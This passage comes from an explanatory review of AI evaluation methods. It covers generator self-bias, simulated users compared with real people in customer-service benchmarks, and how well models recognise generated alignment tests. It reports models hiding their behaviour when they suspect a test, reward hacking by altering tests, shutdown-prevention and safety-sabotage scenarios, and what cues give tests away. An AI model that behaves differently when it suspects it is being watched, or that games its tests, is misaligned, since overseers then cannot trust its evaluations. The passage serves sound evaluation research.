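*EpiQAL* (2026), a test of reasoning about epidemiology, also found that changing the generating model can shift scores while largely preserving rankings. Its researchers took 50 articles for each of the test's three parts and had a model from another family write new questions. The rank correlations between the old and new versions were 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00, even after excluding models from the same family as either generating model. Two of the parts became somewhat harder.

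These results are compatible with Bloom's. An article determines much of what a model can ask about it, and a model simulating a user in distress mostly has to describe a problem. In Bloom, the generating models have to invent the situation and steer the conversation towards the behaviour, so they can differ more.

### Which remedies help

Using several generating models is the best-supported way to reduce self-bias. In the hypothetical table, weighting the three tests equally gives average scores of 75 for model A, 67 for B and 58 for C. The amount by which A exceeds its score on the human-written test falls from 10 points to 2.5, and for B it falls from 10 points to 0.5. Model C, which had no self-bias, now scores 3 points too low. A model that contributed no questions could also score too low.

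Some models write test questions better than others. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six models write questions, then removed any question that failed checks for faults such as ambiguity or a wrong answer. They removed 3.5% of the questions by the best writer and 14.1% of those by the worst. A model's skill at writing tests was only moderately correlated (0.37) with its skill at answering them.

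An evaluator who uses several generating models can also check whether self-bias remains. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) had three models write 560 questions each. After adjusting for question difficulty and each model's general strength, it found no significant advantage for models on questions from their own family. These adjustments matter because the families that write tests often include the strongest models. In *MultivationBench* (2026), models from the generating families scored 5.88 points higher overall but had no extra advantage on model-written tasks.

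Combining generating models doesn't make a test representative, because the mix still depends on which models the evaluator chose. Averaging their results can also make failures harder to find. If conversations run by one of four models show a 1-point difference and those run by the other three show 6 points, the average falls to 4.75. An evaluator who wants to know whether a quirk exists should look at the strongest results separately.

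Leaving out a model's own test removes self-bias more directly, but the models are then scored on different tests. In the hypothetical table, A would average 64.5 on the tests by B and C, while B would average 73 on those by A and C. B would move ahead only because its own hard test no longer counts toward its average. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing two models only on tests that neither wrote. On C's test, A leads B 77 to 70. It is safer to also exclude tests written by close relatives of either model.

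In Bloom's published comparison of 16 models, Opus 4.1 did every job in the evaluation, including generating the scenarios and scoring the results, and several of the targets were Claude models. Familiarity could make Opus 4.1 better at getting other Claude models to misbehave, which would make them look worse, or it could make it more lenient when scoring them. An evaluator would need to repeat the test with a different model in each role to see whether either effect occurs.

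Publishing the full configuration with a score lets others run the same test, though it doesn't remove any bias. The configuration needs to include the settings as well as the models' names. When Gupta and colleagues compared how much four Claude models favoured their own work, changing the evaluator's reasoning effort affected the ranking more than changing the number of examples or the length of the conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the rankings was 0.38 across levels of reasoning effort, compared with 0.66 across numbers of examples and 0.63 across conversation lengths.

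Even a complete configuration may stop working when a company withdraws one of the models. By May 2026, Huang and colleagues could no longer reach five older Claude models through Anthropic's own service. Saving the generated scenarios and transcripts keeps a record of what the test contained, although making them public could let them end up in training data. Before publishing the results, an evaluator can also rerun part of the test with a second generating model and report both scores.

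## Simulated users compared with people in multi-turn tests

Many tests last several turns, so a language model has to play the user during the test. This simulated user controls what information the target model receives, when it receives it and when the conversation ends. Several studies have compared simulated users with people, and scores can change considerably when a person replaces the simulated user.

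### How a simulated user works

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) discusses two alternatives to simulating users. People can play the user, but they are slow, expensive and inconsistent with one another. An evaluator can replay the user's side of an old conversation, but a fixed reply such as "that one" makes no sense if the target model's question is different this time.

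Much of the research on simulated users relies on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which the target model acts as a customer service agent for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). The model has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings. The tools are ordinary programs that act on an invented database, so no model has to make up their outputs.

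Each task gives the simulated user a private instruction. In one task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

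The model playing her receives this instruction and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls, and writes her next message. The agent replies, and the two continue until the simulated user writes a stop signal. A program then checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent told her the two amounts.

This scoring works only if each instruction allows a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations, more than 40 for each shop task, and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. This makes the scoring objective, but it also means that every simulated customer knows exactly what they want, while real customers often don't.

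Each reply also affects the rest of the test. In the refund example, if the simulated customer opens by saying that the heater works and arrived 45 days ago, the assistant doesn't have to find that out. If the customer sends the stop signal at the first "All done!", the assistant has no chance to correct a mistake.

Because the model samples its messages at random, the same instruction produces a different conversation each time. Yao and colleagues use this to measure reliability. If an agent passes a task in $c$ of $n$ runs, they estimate the chance that it would pass $k$ times in a row as

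$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that passes six of eight runs has a 75% chance of passing once but only a 21% chance of passing four times in a row. If simulated customers vary less than real ones, even the 21% figure may be too high.

In *τ²-Bench*, by Barres and Dong (2025), the simulated user can also use tools, for example to change settings on a phone. The phone's state limits what the user can truthfully report. The auditors in alignment tests also play users, but they try to bring out a particular behaviour, whereas these simulated customers only try to get their problem solved.

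### People and simulators on the same 165 tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States take over the customer's role in τ-bench. The participants read the same instructions and talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2, producing three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. The researchers then ran the tasks with 31 simulated users. The table compares people with one of these simulators, GPT-4o.

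| Share of the user's messages that... | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach ("let's try...") | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators tend to give more information up front than people do. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. The participant sent eight messages in all. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered every part of the agent's first question in full sentences, writing that the customer didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages.

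Simulated users express uncertainty and ask for clarification at different rates than people do, and the differences depend on the simulator. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users, rarely hedged, and 10.6% of its messages expressed certainty, compared with 1.0% of people's. On a subset of 50 tasks, 0.8% of people's messages asked the agent to clarify something, while GPT-5-mini, given the standard prompt, never did.

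People were also blunter than simulated users when the agent made a mistake. After the agent opened the wrong flight booking, one participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer in the same task, apologised and suggested what the agent could do next. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the pattern. Their broader measure counts words such as "unacceptable" or "instead" in all of the customer's messages, not only those that follow a mistake, so it is only a rough guide to how people object to mistakes.

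The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with human users and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Its pass rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people, probably because the models made its job easier. The rate was lower with all four simulators trained to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. A simulator could therefore match the human pass rate by being too cooperative in some conversations and failing to follow its instructions in others.

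More capable models aren't necessarily better at simulating users. On an index that combines behaviour, pass rates and ratings of the agent, one group of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with the others. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7.

The gap between these simulators and ordinary customers could be even larger. The participants were acting out someone else's problem, and the researchers discarded conversations that a judge model rated as careless or poorly acted. This filtering was reasonable quality control, but it may have removed some of the least cooperative people.

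Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the behaviour by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On the 50-task subset, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment was small, so a better prompt may still work.

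### Simulated users as judges of the agent

Participants and simulators both rated the agent after each conversation. GPT-5.1's ratings were fairly typical of the simulators'. It scored the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human, on a three-point scale. It also gave higher ratings than people did for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task completion.

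Participants' judgments also differed from the automatic check's results. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some participants may have overlooked an error in an order, and τ-bench has known faults in its tasks and scoring. The check also passes an agent that correctly refuses a request, even though the customer may not get what they wanted. A pass rate therefore doesn't measure customer satisfaction, even when real people play the customers.

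### Results by task difficulty and dialect

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used only the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed the model playing the customer. The agent passed 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of simulator alone can change a score by almost nine points, so two similar agents could swap ranks if evaluators test them with different simulators.

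The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three for each possible pass rate in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). They measured the gap between people and the simulator as

$$\text{gap} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's pass rate on tasks at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level.

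Averaged over the six difficulty levels, the agent's pass rate was 45.2% with US participants and 50% with the simulator, the latter because of how the researchers chose the tasks. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Within each level, the pass rates differed by an average of 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, which the agent always failed with the simulator, it passed 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it passed 60% of the time with the simulator, it passed 39.0% of the time with people.

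The result for the hardest tasks may partly reflect how the researchers selected them. A task that the agent would pass 20% of the time in the long run still has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they seemed. Selection doesn't explain the result for the moderately difficult tasks, because their 60% pass rate was below the 67.8% average for all shop tasks and was more likely lowered by bad luck than raised by good luck. The simulator probably made those tasks too easy, though with three tasks per level, one unusual task could account for much of the difference.

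The gap also depended on who was talking to the agent. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group the researchers recruited in all four countries.

| Group | Gap from simulator (points) | Agent's pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

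Across all ages in the US, the agent passed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The Standard American English speakers were White and the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from any other differences between them. Differences between the countries were not significant. The simulator matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian participants worst, but most groups had only about 40 people, so the exact order of the groups is uncertain.

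The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of those with people, while the user alone was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. People misread the task, left things ambiguous or did only part of what the instructions asked. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might therefore improve the agent's accuracy with tools when customers mostly need it to notice misunderstandings. Real customers have no script to misread, although they can be unclear about what they want.

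### Comparing simulators with WildChat users

In τ-bench, the human participants are also playing roles. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) instead used real conversations from WildChat, 5,000 about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model summarised each user's goal, and each of 24 simulators then pursued these goals in new conversations with an assistant.

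Comparing the wording directly would mostly show that the topics match, so a model first described how each user behaved. The descriptions cover things like how users make requests, respond to answers, give background and express themselves. The researchers turned the descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If $P_c$ is the share of real users in cluster $c$ and $Q_c$ the share of simulated ones, the distance between the two groups is

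$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \log\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \log\frac{Q_c}{M_c}, \qquad M_c = \frac{P_c + Q_c}{2}$$

This measure is 0 if simulated users and people are spread over the clusters in the same way, and it rises when simulators miss common behaviours or add rare ones.

To see how low the distance could reasonably go, Mehri and colleagues compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals. The distance was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator on coding, had a distance of 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing, nearly nine times and 23 times the distances between real users. UserLM-8B was closer on writing, at 0.411, but its training data included WildChat.

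When simulating users on coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some behaviours well, such as asking for alternatives, rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out errors. It didn't reproduce the terse, businesslike users who simply give orders, and it produced overenthusiastic users who offered greetings, farewells and a lot of thanks. The τ-bench participants differed from simulators in much the same way, although these participants had a different task and a script.

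Part of the gap between simulated and real users may come from the assistants they talked to. WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulators talked to a Qwen model from 2026. Users behave differently after a wrong answer than after a right one, and the comparison between two groups of real users doesn't include this difference in assistants. It could affect all 24 simulators, so their ranking is probably more reliable than the size of the gap.

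Many of the simulators behaved alike, which limits what an evaluator can gain by mixing them. Mehri and colleagues tested pairs of simulators, picking one at random for each conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together scored 0.226 on coding and 0.459 on writing, compared with 0.246 and 0.466 for the better of the two alone (lower is better). Pairing them closed about 9% of the remaining gap to real users on coding and less than 2% on writing. Pairing GPT-5.4 with the very different UserLM-8B improved the writing score to 0.401 but made the coding score slightly worse than GPT-5.4's alone. Mixing Claude Haiku 4.5 with a similar but better simulator gave a worse score than the better one alone.

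### Following the script and resembling a person

A simulated user can also fail by ignoring its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested whether seven simulated users followed their private instructions in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. One rule was to withhold specific information until the agent asked for it. In a telecoms task, a simulated customer began with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The task was meant to test whether the agent would ask for those details, but the customer had already given them.

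The agent was always GPT-5.5, but its average pass rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulated user. In 24.4% of the conversations that the agent passed, the simulated user had broken at least one instruction. The most common fault was giving information too early (480 cases), which changed the pass rate by only about four percentage points on average. Abandoning or changing the goal was less common (134 cases) but lowered the pass rate by about 52 points.

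An evaluator who looks only at the pass rate would therefore miss the most common fault. The agent passed 94.7% of the telecoms tasks with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the simulated user, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47.4% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7%. When the simulated user gave information too early and the agent still passed, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. An agent trained on these conversations would get the same reward for doing less of the work.

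The scores for following instructions are uncertain because Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and applied them. In 54 telecoms conversations, the simulated user never made a change to its phone that the task required, yet Opus 4.8 found no fault in 23 of them.

Jain and Sandhu stress that a simulated user can follow its script without resembling a person. Real callers sometimes give their name and number before anyone asks. Seshadri and colleagues' participants often strayed from their instructions too, so a simulator that never did would be unlike them. Testing whether an agent can gather information requires a simulated user that sticks to the script, but estimating how often the agent will succeed with customers requires one that makes the same mistakes as customers, about as often as they do.

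Measures of realism can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three earlier sets of measures each detected only five or six of the faults, and their combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed both the faults and the measures. One part of that set still gave a higher score to users who stopped too early, because the unaltered simulator talked for longer than real users and cutting it off made it look more realistic. None of the six simulators they compared was best at all three of ranking agents, matching overall behaviour and representing individual users.

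### Which conclusions simulated users support

The case for simulators is mostly practical. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, simulating the user's side of a conversation cost about 1.75 cents with Gemma 31B, an open model that followed its instructions in 84.5% of conversations. A thousand conversations would cost about $17.50, not counting the agent. A developer can repeat the same tasks after every change, which would be impractical with hundreds of volunteers. Despite their results, Zhou, Sun and colleagues consider simulators valuable for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models.

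Simulated users have clear advantages in cost and repeatability, but there is less evidence that tests using them rank agents correctly. Both τ-bench studies paired people with only one agent, so they can't show whether tests with people and tests with simulators would rank several agents the same way. Large differences between agents in simulated tests probably also appear with people. Using simulated users to compare an agent that asks good questions with one that guesses is riskier, because a simulated user who volunteers all the information hides the difference.

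Simulators are also useful for finding failures if someone reads the transcripts to check what caused them. In Seshadri and colleagues' sample, the simulated user alone caused 40% of the failures, and those would be weak evidence about the agent.

The defence doesn't apply to claims about success rates with real customers or about what a particular person would do. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, then gave a model each person's profile and the same tasks. The simulated shoppers took a similar number of turns and usually made the same decision about whether to buy, but only about 2% chose the same product as the person they simulated.

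Training simulators on human conversations may bring agents' success rates closer to those measured with people. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent passed 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks when recent general-purpose models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did. With models built to simulate users, the pass rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure. However, Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the difference comes from the better agent. They also found that agents trained with their simulator did better with nine other simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agents would do better with people.

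Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the main conclusions hold. The choice of people also affects the results. Seshadri and colleagues found a gap of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so testing only the first group would have missed the larger gap.

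## Whether the tested model can tell generated scenarios from real use

The tested model may also recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions its suspicion. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its score won't predict how it behaves with real users, even when the test covers the right situations in the right proportions.

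### How recognition distorts a score

Consider a single kind of request, such as customers asking for refunds that the shop's policy doesn't allow. Let $a_{\text{test}}$ be the share of test conversations in which the assistant suspects a test, and $a_{\text{real}}$ the share of real conversations in which it does. Let $f_s$ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and $f_n$ its failure rate when it doesn't. If the two sets of conversations are otherwise alike, then

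$$\text{measured rate} - \text{true rate} = (a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{real}})(f_s - f_n)$$

Suppose the assistant wrongly promises a refund in 10% of conversations when it doesn't suspect a test, and in 2% when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of the test conversations and 5% of the real ones, the measured failure rate is 2.8% and the rate in real use is 9.6%.

The error is zero if either bracket is zero, which would happen if a model recognised every test but behaved the same anyway, or if it suspected real users just as often as simulated ones. The error can also run in the opposite direction, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may play along and misbehave more than it would with a real user.

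Recognition matters for finding failures too. When a model has recognised a test, a failure still deserves a closer look, but the evaluator learns much less from a pass.

### How often models recognise a test

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared real ChatGPT conversations with six groups of established tests. GPT-5.2 produced the responses in both. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as a test or ordinary use. Other monitors searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it.

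| Transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100.00% | 0.000% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0.000% | 1.46% |
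| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0.000% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0.000% | 16.91% |

When GPT-5.2 instead wrote new replies to messages from earlier real conversations, the copies classified 5.12% of the results as tests, about the same share as for real traffic.

These figures don't show that model-generated text reveals a test, because many of the tests, such as the AIME mathematics competition for school students, weren't model-generated. Williams and colleagues found that the copies relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations the copies mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

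The first column also measures something different from the other two. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking a model about a transcript afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised the test while answering. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* treats unprompted mentions of a test as a lower bound on awareness, and success at identifying a test when asked as closer to an upper bound. For the reward-hacking tests, the two rates are 1.2% and 100%, so they barely constrain $a_{\text{test}}$.

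### The realism win rate

Another drawback of asking a model to judge one transcript at a time is that some models label real conversations as tests with great confidence. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose realism ratings of real sessions clustered near the two ends of a scale from 0 to 10.

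They prefer the realism win rate, which relies on comparisons. A judge model reads a test transcript and a real one, knowing that one of them is a test, and ranks them by realism. The evaluator repeats this with $N$ real transcripts:

$$\text{realism win rate} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the judge takes the test for the real one}}{N}$$

If a judge can't tell generated scenarios from real use, the win rate will be about 50%, because the judge is guessing. A win rate of 5% means the judge spots the test in 19 of every 20 pairs.

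Even real transcripts don't always score 50%, since some look more typical than others. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, ten real coding sessions averaged 43% against a separate set of 30 real sessions. A test based on those ten sessions that also scored 43% would therefore look as realistic to that judge as the sessions themselves.

### Cues from the environment and from the task

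*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) identifies the simulated environment, including the user's behaviour and the tools' output, as one of two sources of suspicion. Its examples of poor simulation include tool responses that look obviously fake and suspiciously convenient tools. In the continuation audits, Kimi K3 wrote that an invented file-version identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

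The other source is the task itself. A model may suspect a test because the situation is unusual or the stakes are very high, however well the auditor simulates it. For example, the shop's assistant might find an unprotected file containing every customer's card details while handling an $80 refund. Looking up the same order twice and getting two delivery dates would be an environment cue instead.

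Souly and colleagues collected records of their institute's work with Claude Code. A language model summarised the tasks, and an improved version of Petri recreated them with simulated users and tools. When shown a recreated session and a real one, most of the tested models did worse than chance at identifying the test. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models identified simulated sessions much more reliably when those sessions offered a chance to sabotage safety research, and they often gave the sensitive, high-stakes situation as their reason.

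Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspicious. The model would probably also suspect a test if it met the same task in deployment, so $a_{\text{test}}$ and $a_{\text{real}}$ would be about equal for that kind of task. Suspicion caused by a poor simulation, however, would not arise in real use.

Some evidence supports this argument. Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real transcripts, and it rated harmful conversations from WildChat as the least realistic. They also gave the opening messages of harmful WildChat conversations to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and about 1% of the models' responses mentioned that they might be in a test. So real users' requests do sometimes lead models to mention a possible test, but given the low rate, it is unclear whether this happens as often as in tests with the same kind of request.

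According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario in several open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). Making the tool output more realistic may therefore change little if the model is suspicious because the task seems implausible.

### Petri's realism classifier and revised seeds

In Petri's second version, Anthropic added the classifier for implausible moves and revised the seeds to remove environment cues without changing the task. The revised seeds give people and places specific, varied names and no longer suggest that nobody is watching.

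Anthropic tested these changes on ten target models, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced stated evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2% and the revised seeds alone by 21.7%. These are relative reductions, so a 47.3% drop would take a model that mentioned a test in 20% of transcripts down to about 10.5%.

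The researchers chose the changes based on what models stated in their reasoning. They expect unstated suspicion to fall as well, but have no concrete evidence of how much. Some target models missed the less conspicuous opportunities in the revised tests, so a lower failure rate on those tests is hard to interpret without reading the transcripts.

### Real prompts, tools and code

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real materials to copy or adapt, including system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool definitions and codebases. They then ran 50 audits for reward hacking, which here means altering the tests to make a coding task appear complete. In each audit, the user asked the target to fix a bug and leave the tests alone, but one test was impossible to pass.

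The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged transcripts as "too clean" much less often but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, perhaps because a real codebase is harder for an auditor to keep track of. Less relevant codebases worked almost as well.

The improvement was much smaller in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. With the real materials alone, the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the seed to make the story more plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the new seed raised it only to 19.3%. These figures come from a different set of real transcripts, so they aren't directly comparable with the 32.8%. They do suggest that the implausible story was the main problem.

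Real materials also help a model simulate tools. In work on internal coding sessions at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The simulator's win rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, few outside evaluators have such complete records.

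Another option is to start from a real session. In the continuation audits, an auditor takes over partway through a recorded coding session and steers it towards the behaviour of interest. The finished transcripts had an average win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits that the same researchers built from scratch. In the 900 audits, no target model stated outright that it was in a test, and only five transcripts showed some uncertainty about it.

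These results are encouraging, but the judge read the real opening as well as the generated continuation, which lasted at most three exchanges. The source session accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates, so much of the realism probably came from the opening. A harder test of the generated part would compare only the final exchanges with those of the original session.

### Why more natural wording isn't enough

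Simulated users often write unlike people, so more realistic wording may make tests harder to recognise. Researchers had a language model describe opening messages from WildChat, then trained base models to write each message from its description. They also showed a base model without this training many pairs of descriptions and messages. Both methods produced messages that were much harder to distinguish from real ones than those written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a chat model, even when Haiku was given many examples.

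The researchers then gave Petri's auditor one of these generators, the untrained Llama 3.1 405B with its examples, and ran 50 audits for sycophancy. The win rate for the first message rose from 23% to 47%, so its wording was almost as convincing as a real user's. The win rate for whole transcripts did not improve.

The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the generator, it cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of comparisons, down from 21%, but it still often cited a harmful subject or an overly tidy story. In one case, it wrote that people in a mental health crisis rarely follow such a neat story or test the assistant's reasoning so systematically.

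When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it also often cited harmful content, but it rarely mentioned a tidy story. Harmful content therefore makes both kinds of conversation look suspicious, whereas a tidy story seems to be a sign of a generated one. This inference relies on the judge's stated reasons, which may not be what decided its answer.

Adding typos to the simulated user's messages is therefore unlikely to help much if the conversation still escalates neatly towards the behaviour under test. An auditor could include unrelated questions, abandoned topics and changes of mind, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

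### Critique refinement

Another method, critique refinement, improves every move the auditor makes, including its tool outputs. The auditor drafts a move, and a copy of the target model suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor then revises the draft, and another copy of the target picks the more convincing version. The strongest setting tested on all four models in the table starts with four drafts, revises each twice, then chooses among the four winners.

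The researchers ran this on 149 of Petri's seeds, without letting the auditor roll conversations back. A copy of the target model also judged the win rate.

| Target model | Standard Petri | With critique refinement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The win rate increased about threefold or more for the first three models, but all four models still identified the test in at least 74% of pairs.

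The method can also pull an audit away from its purpose. A judge scored, from 0 to 1, how well the audits of GPT-5.5 followed their seeds, and the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The drop came from GPT-5.5's own suggestions, only about 9% of which stayed focused on the seed's goal, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. The gains in realism remained when the researchers counted only audits that stayed close to their seeds.

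An evaluator could instead spend the same money on longer audits. When the researchers let the auditor take 235 turns and try several branches, the worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than the refined audits. But even the most realistic branch for Sonnet 4.6 had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds. Longer searches are therefore better for finding failures in current models, while critique refinement is more useful when the evaluator worries that a model behaves well only because it suspects a test.

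For coding agents, the researchers also placed the target inside software that developers use, such as Claude Code, while the auditor still supplied the messages and tool results. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%. Combining this setup with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target on these seeds.

To remove task cues, they then recreated ordinary tasks from the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. The best single method still had a win rate below 20% on both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had tested older models in a different simulation and found that, on ordinary coding tasks, the models distinguished it from real use with near-chance accuracy. The later result suggests that newer models may detect simulations that older ones could not, although the difference in simulations could also explain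 part of the gap.

### Problems with the realism win rate

The order of the transcripts can strongly affect the result. In one experiment, researchers compared ten tests about shutdown and scheming with ten WildChat transcripts, placing each test first in half the comparisons and second in the rest. When the test came second, the win rate was 30 to 43 points higher with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 7 to 9 points higher with Opus 4.5.

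Balancing the order doesn't resolve a second discrepancy. When the same judges rated each transcript separately, they gave every test a lower realism score than every real transcript, which implies a win rate of 0%. In balanced comparisons, however, the win rate was 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 and about 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. A high win rate may therefore reflect a judge's confusion when it sees two transcripts as much as the realism of the test. The experiment was small, though, and it isn't clear which method better reflects what a model notices while it is working.

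Kissane and colleagues also used Sonnet 4.5 as their main judge. The same judge assessed both versions of the audits, so order alone is unlikely to explain the rise they found, from 4.6% to 32.8%. The exact figure of 32.8% is less reliable than the rise itself.

Win rates can be much lower with more capable judges. In an early version of the critique refinement experiment, before any refinement, Haiku 4.5 mistook the test for the real transcript in 66% of pairs, while Opus 4.7 did so in 3%. A win rate above 50% may just result from the judge's errors about what real use looks like, so it doesn't show that a test is more realistic than real use.

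The choice of real transcripts also matters. If a test involves an attempted crime and the real transcripts are all about routine coding, a judge can pick out the test by its subject. Kissane and colleagues added harmful and unusual WildChat conversations to one of their comparison sets for this reason, but Sonnet 4.5 suspected those of being tests too. A fair comparison needs real cases with similar stakes, which may not exist for the rarest situations.

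In critique refinement, copies of the same model suggest changes, choose between versions and judge the final result, so some of the gain could come from matching that model's preferences. This is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because early experiments with other judges also found improvements, but nobody has checked these win rates against human judgments.

### Whether more realism changes behaviour

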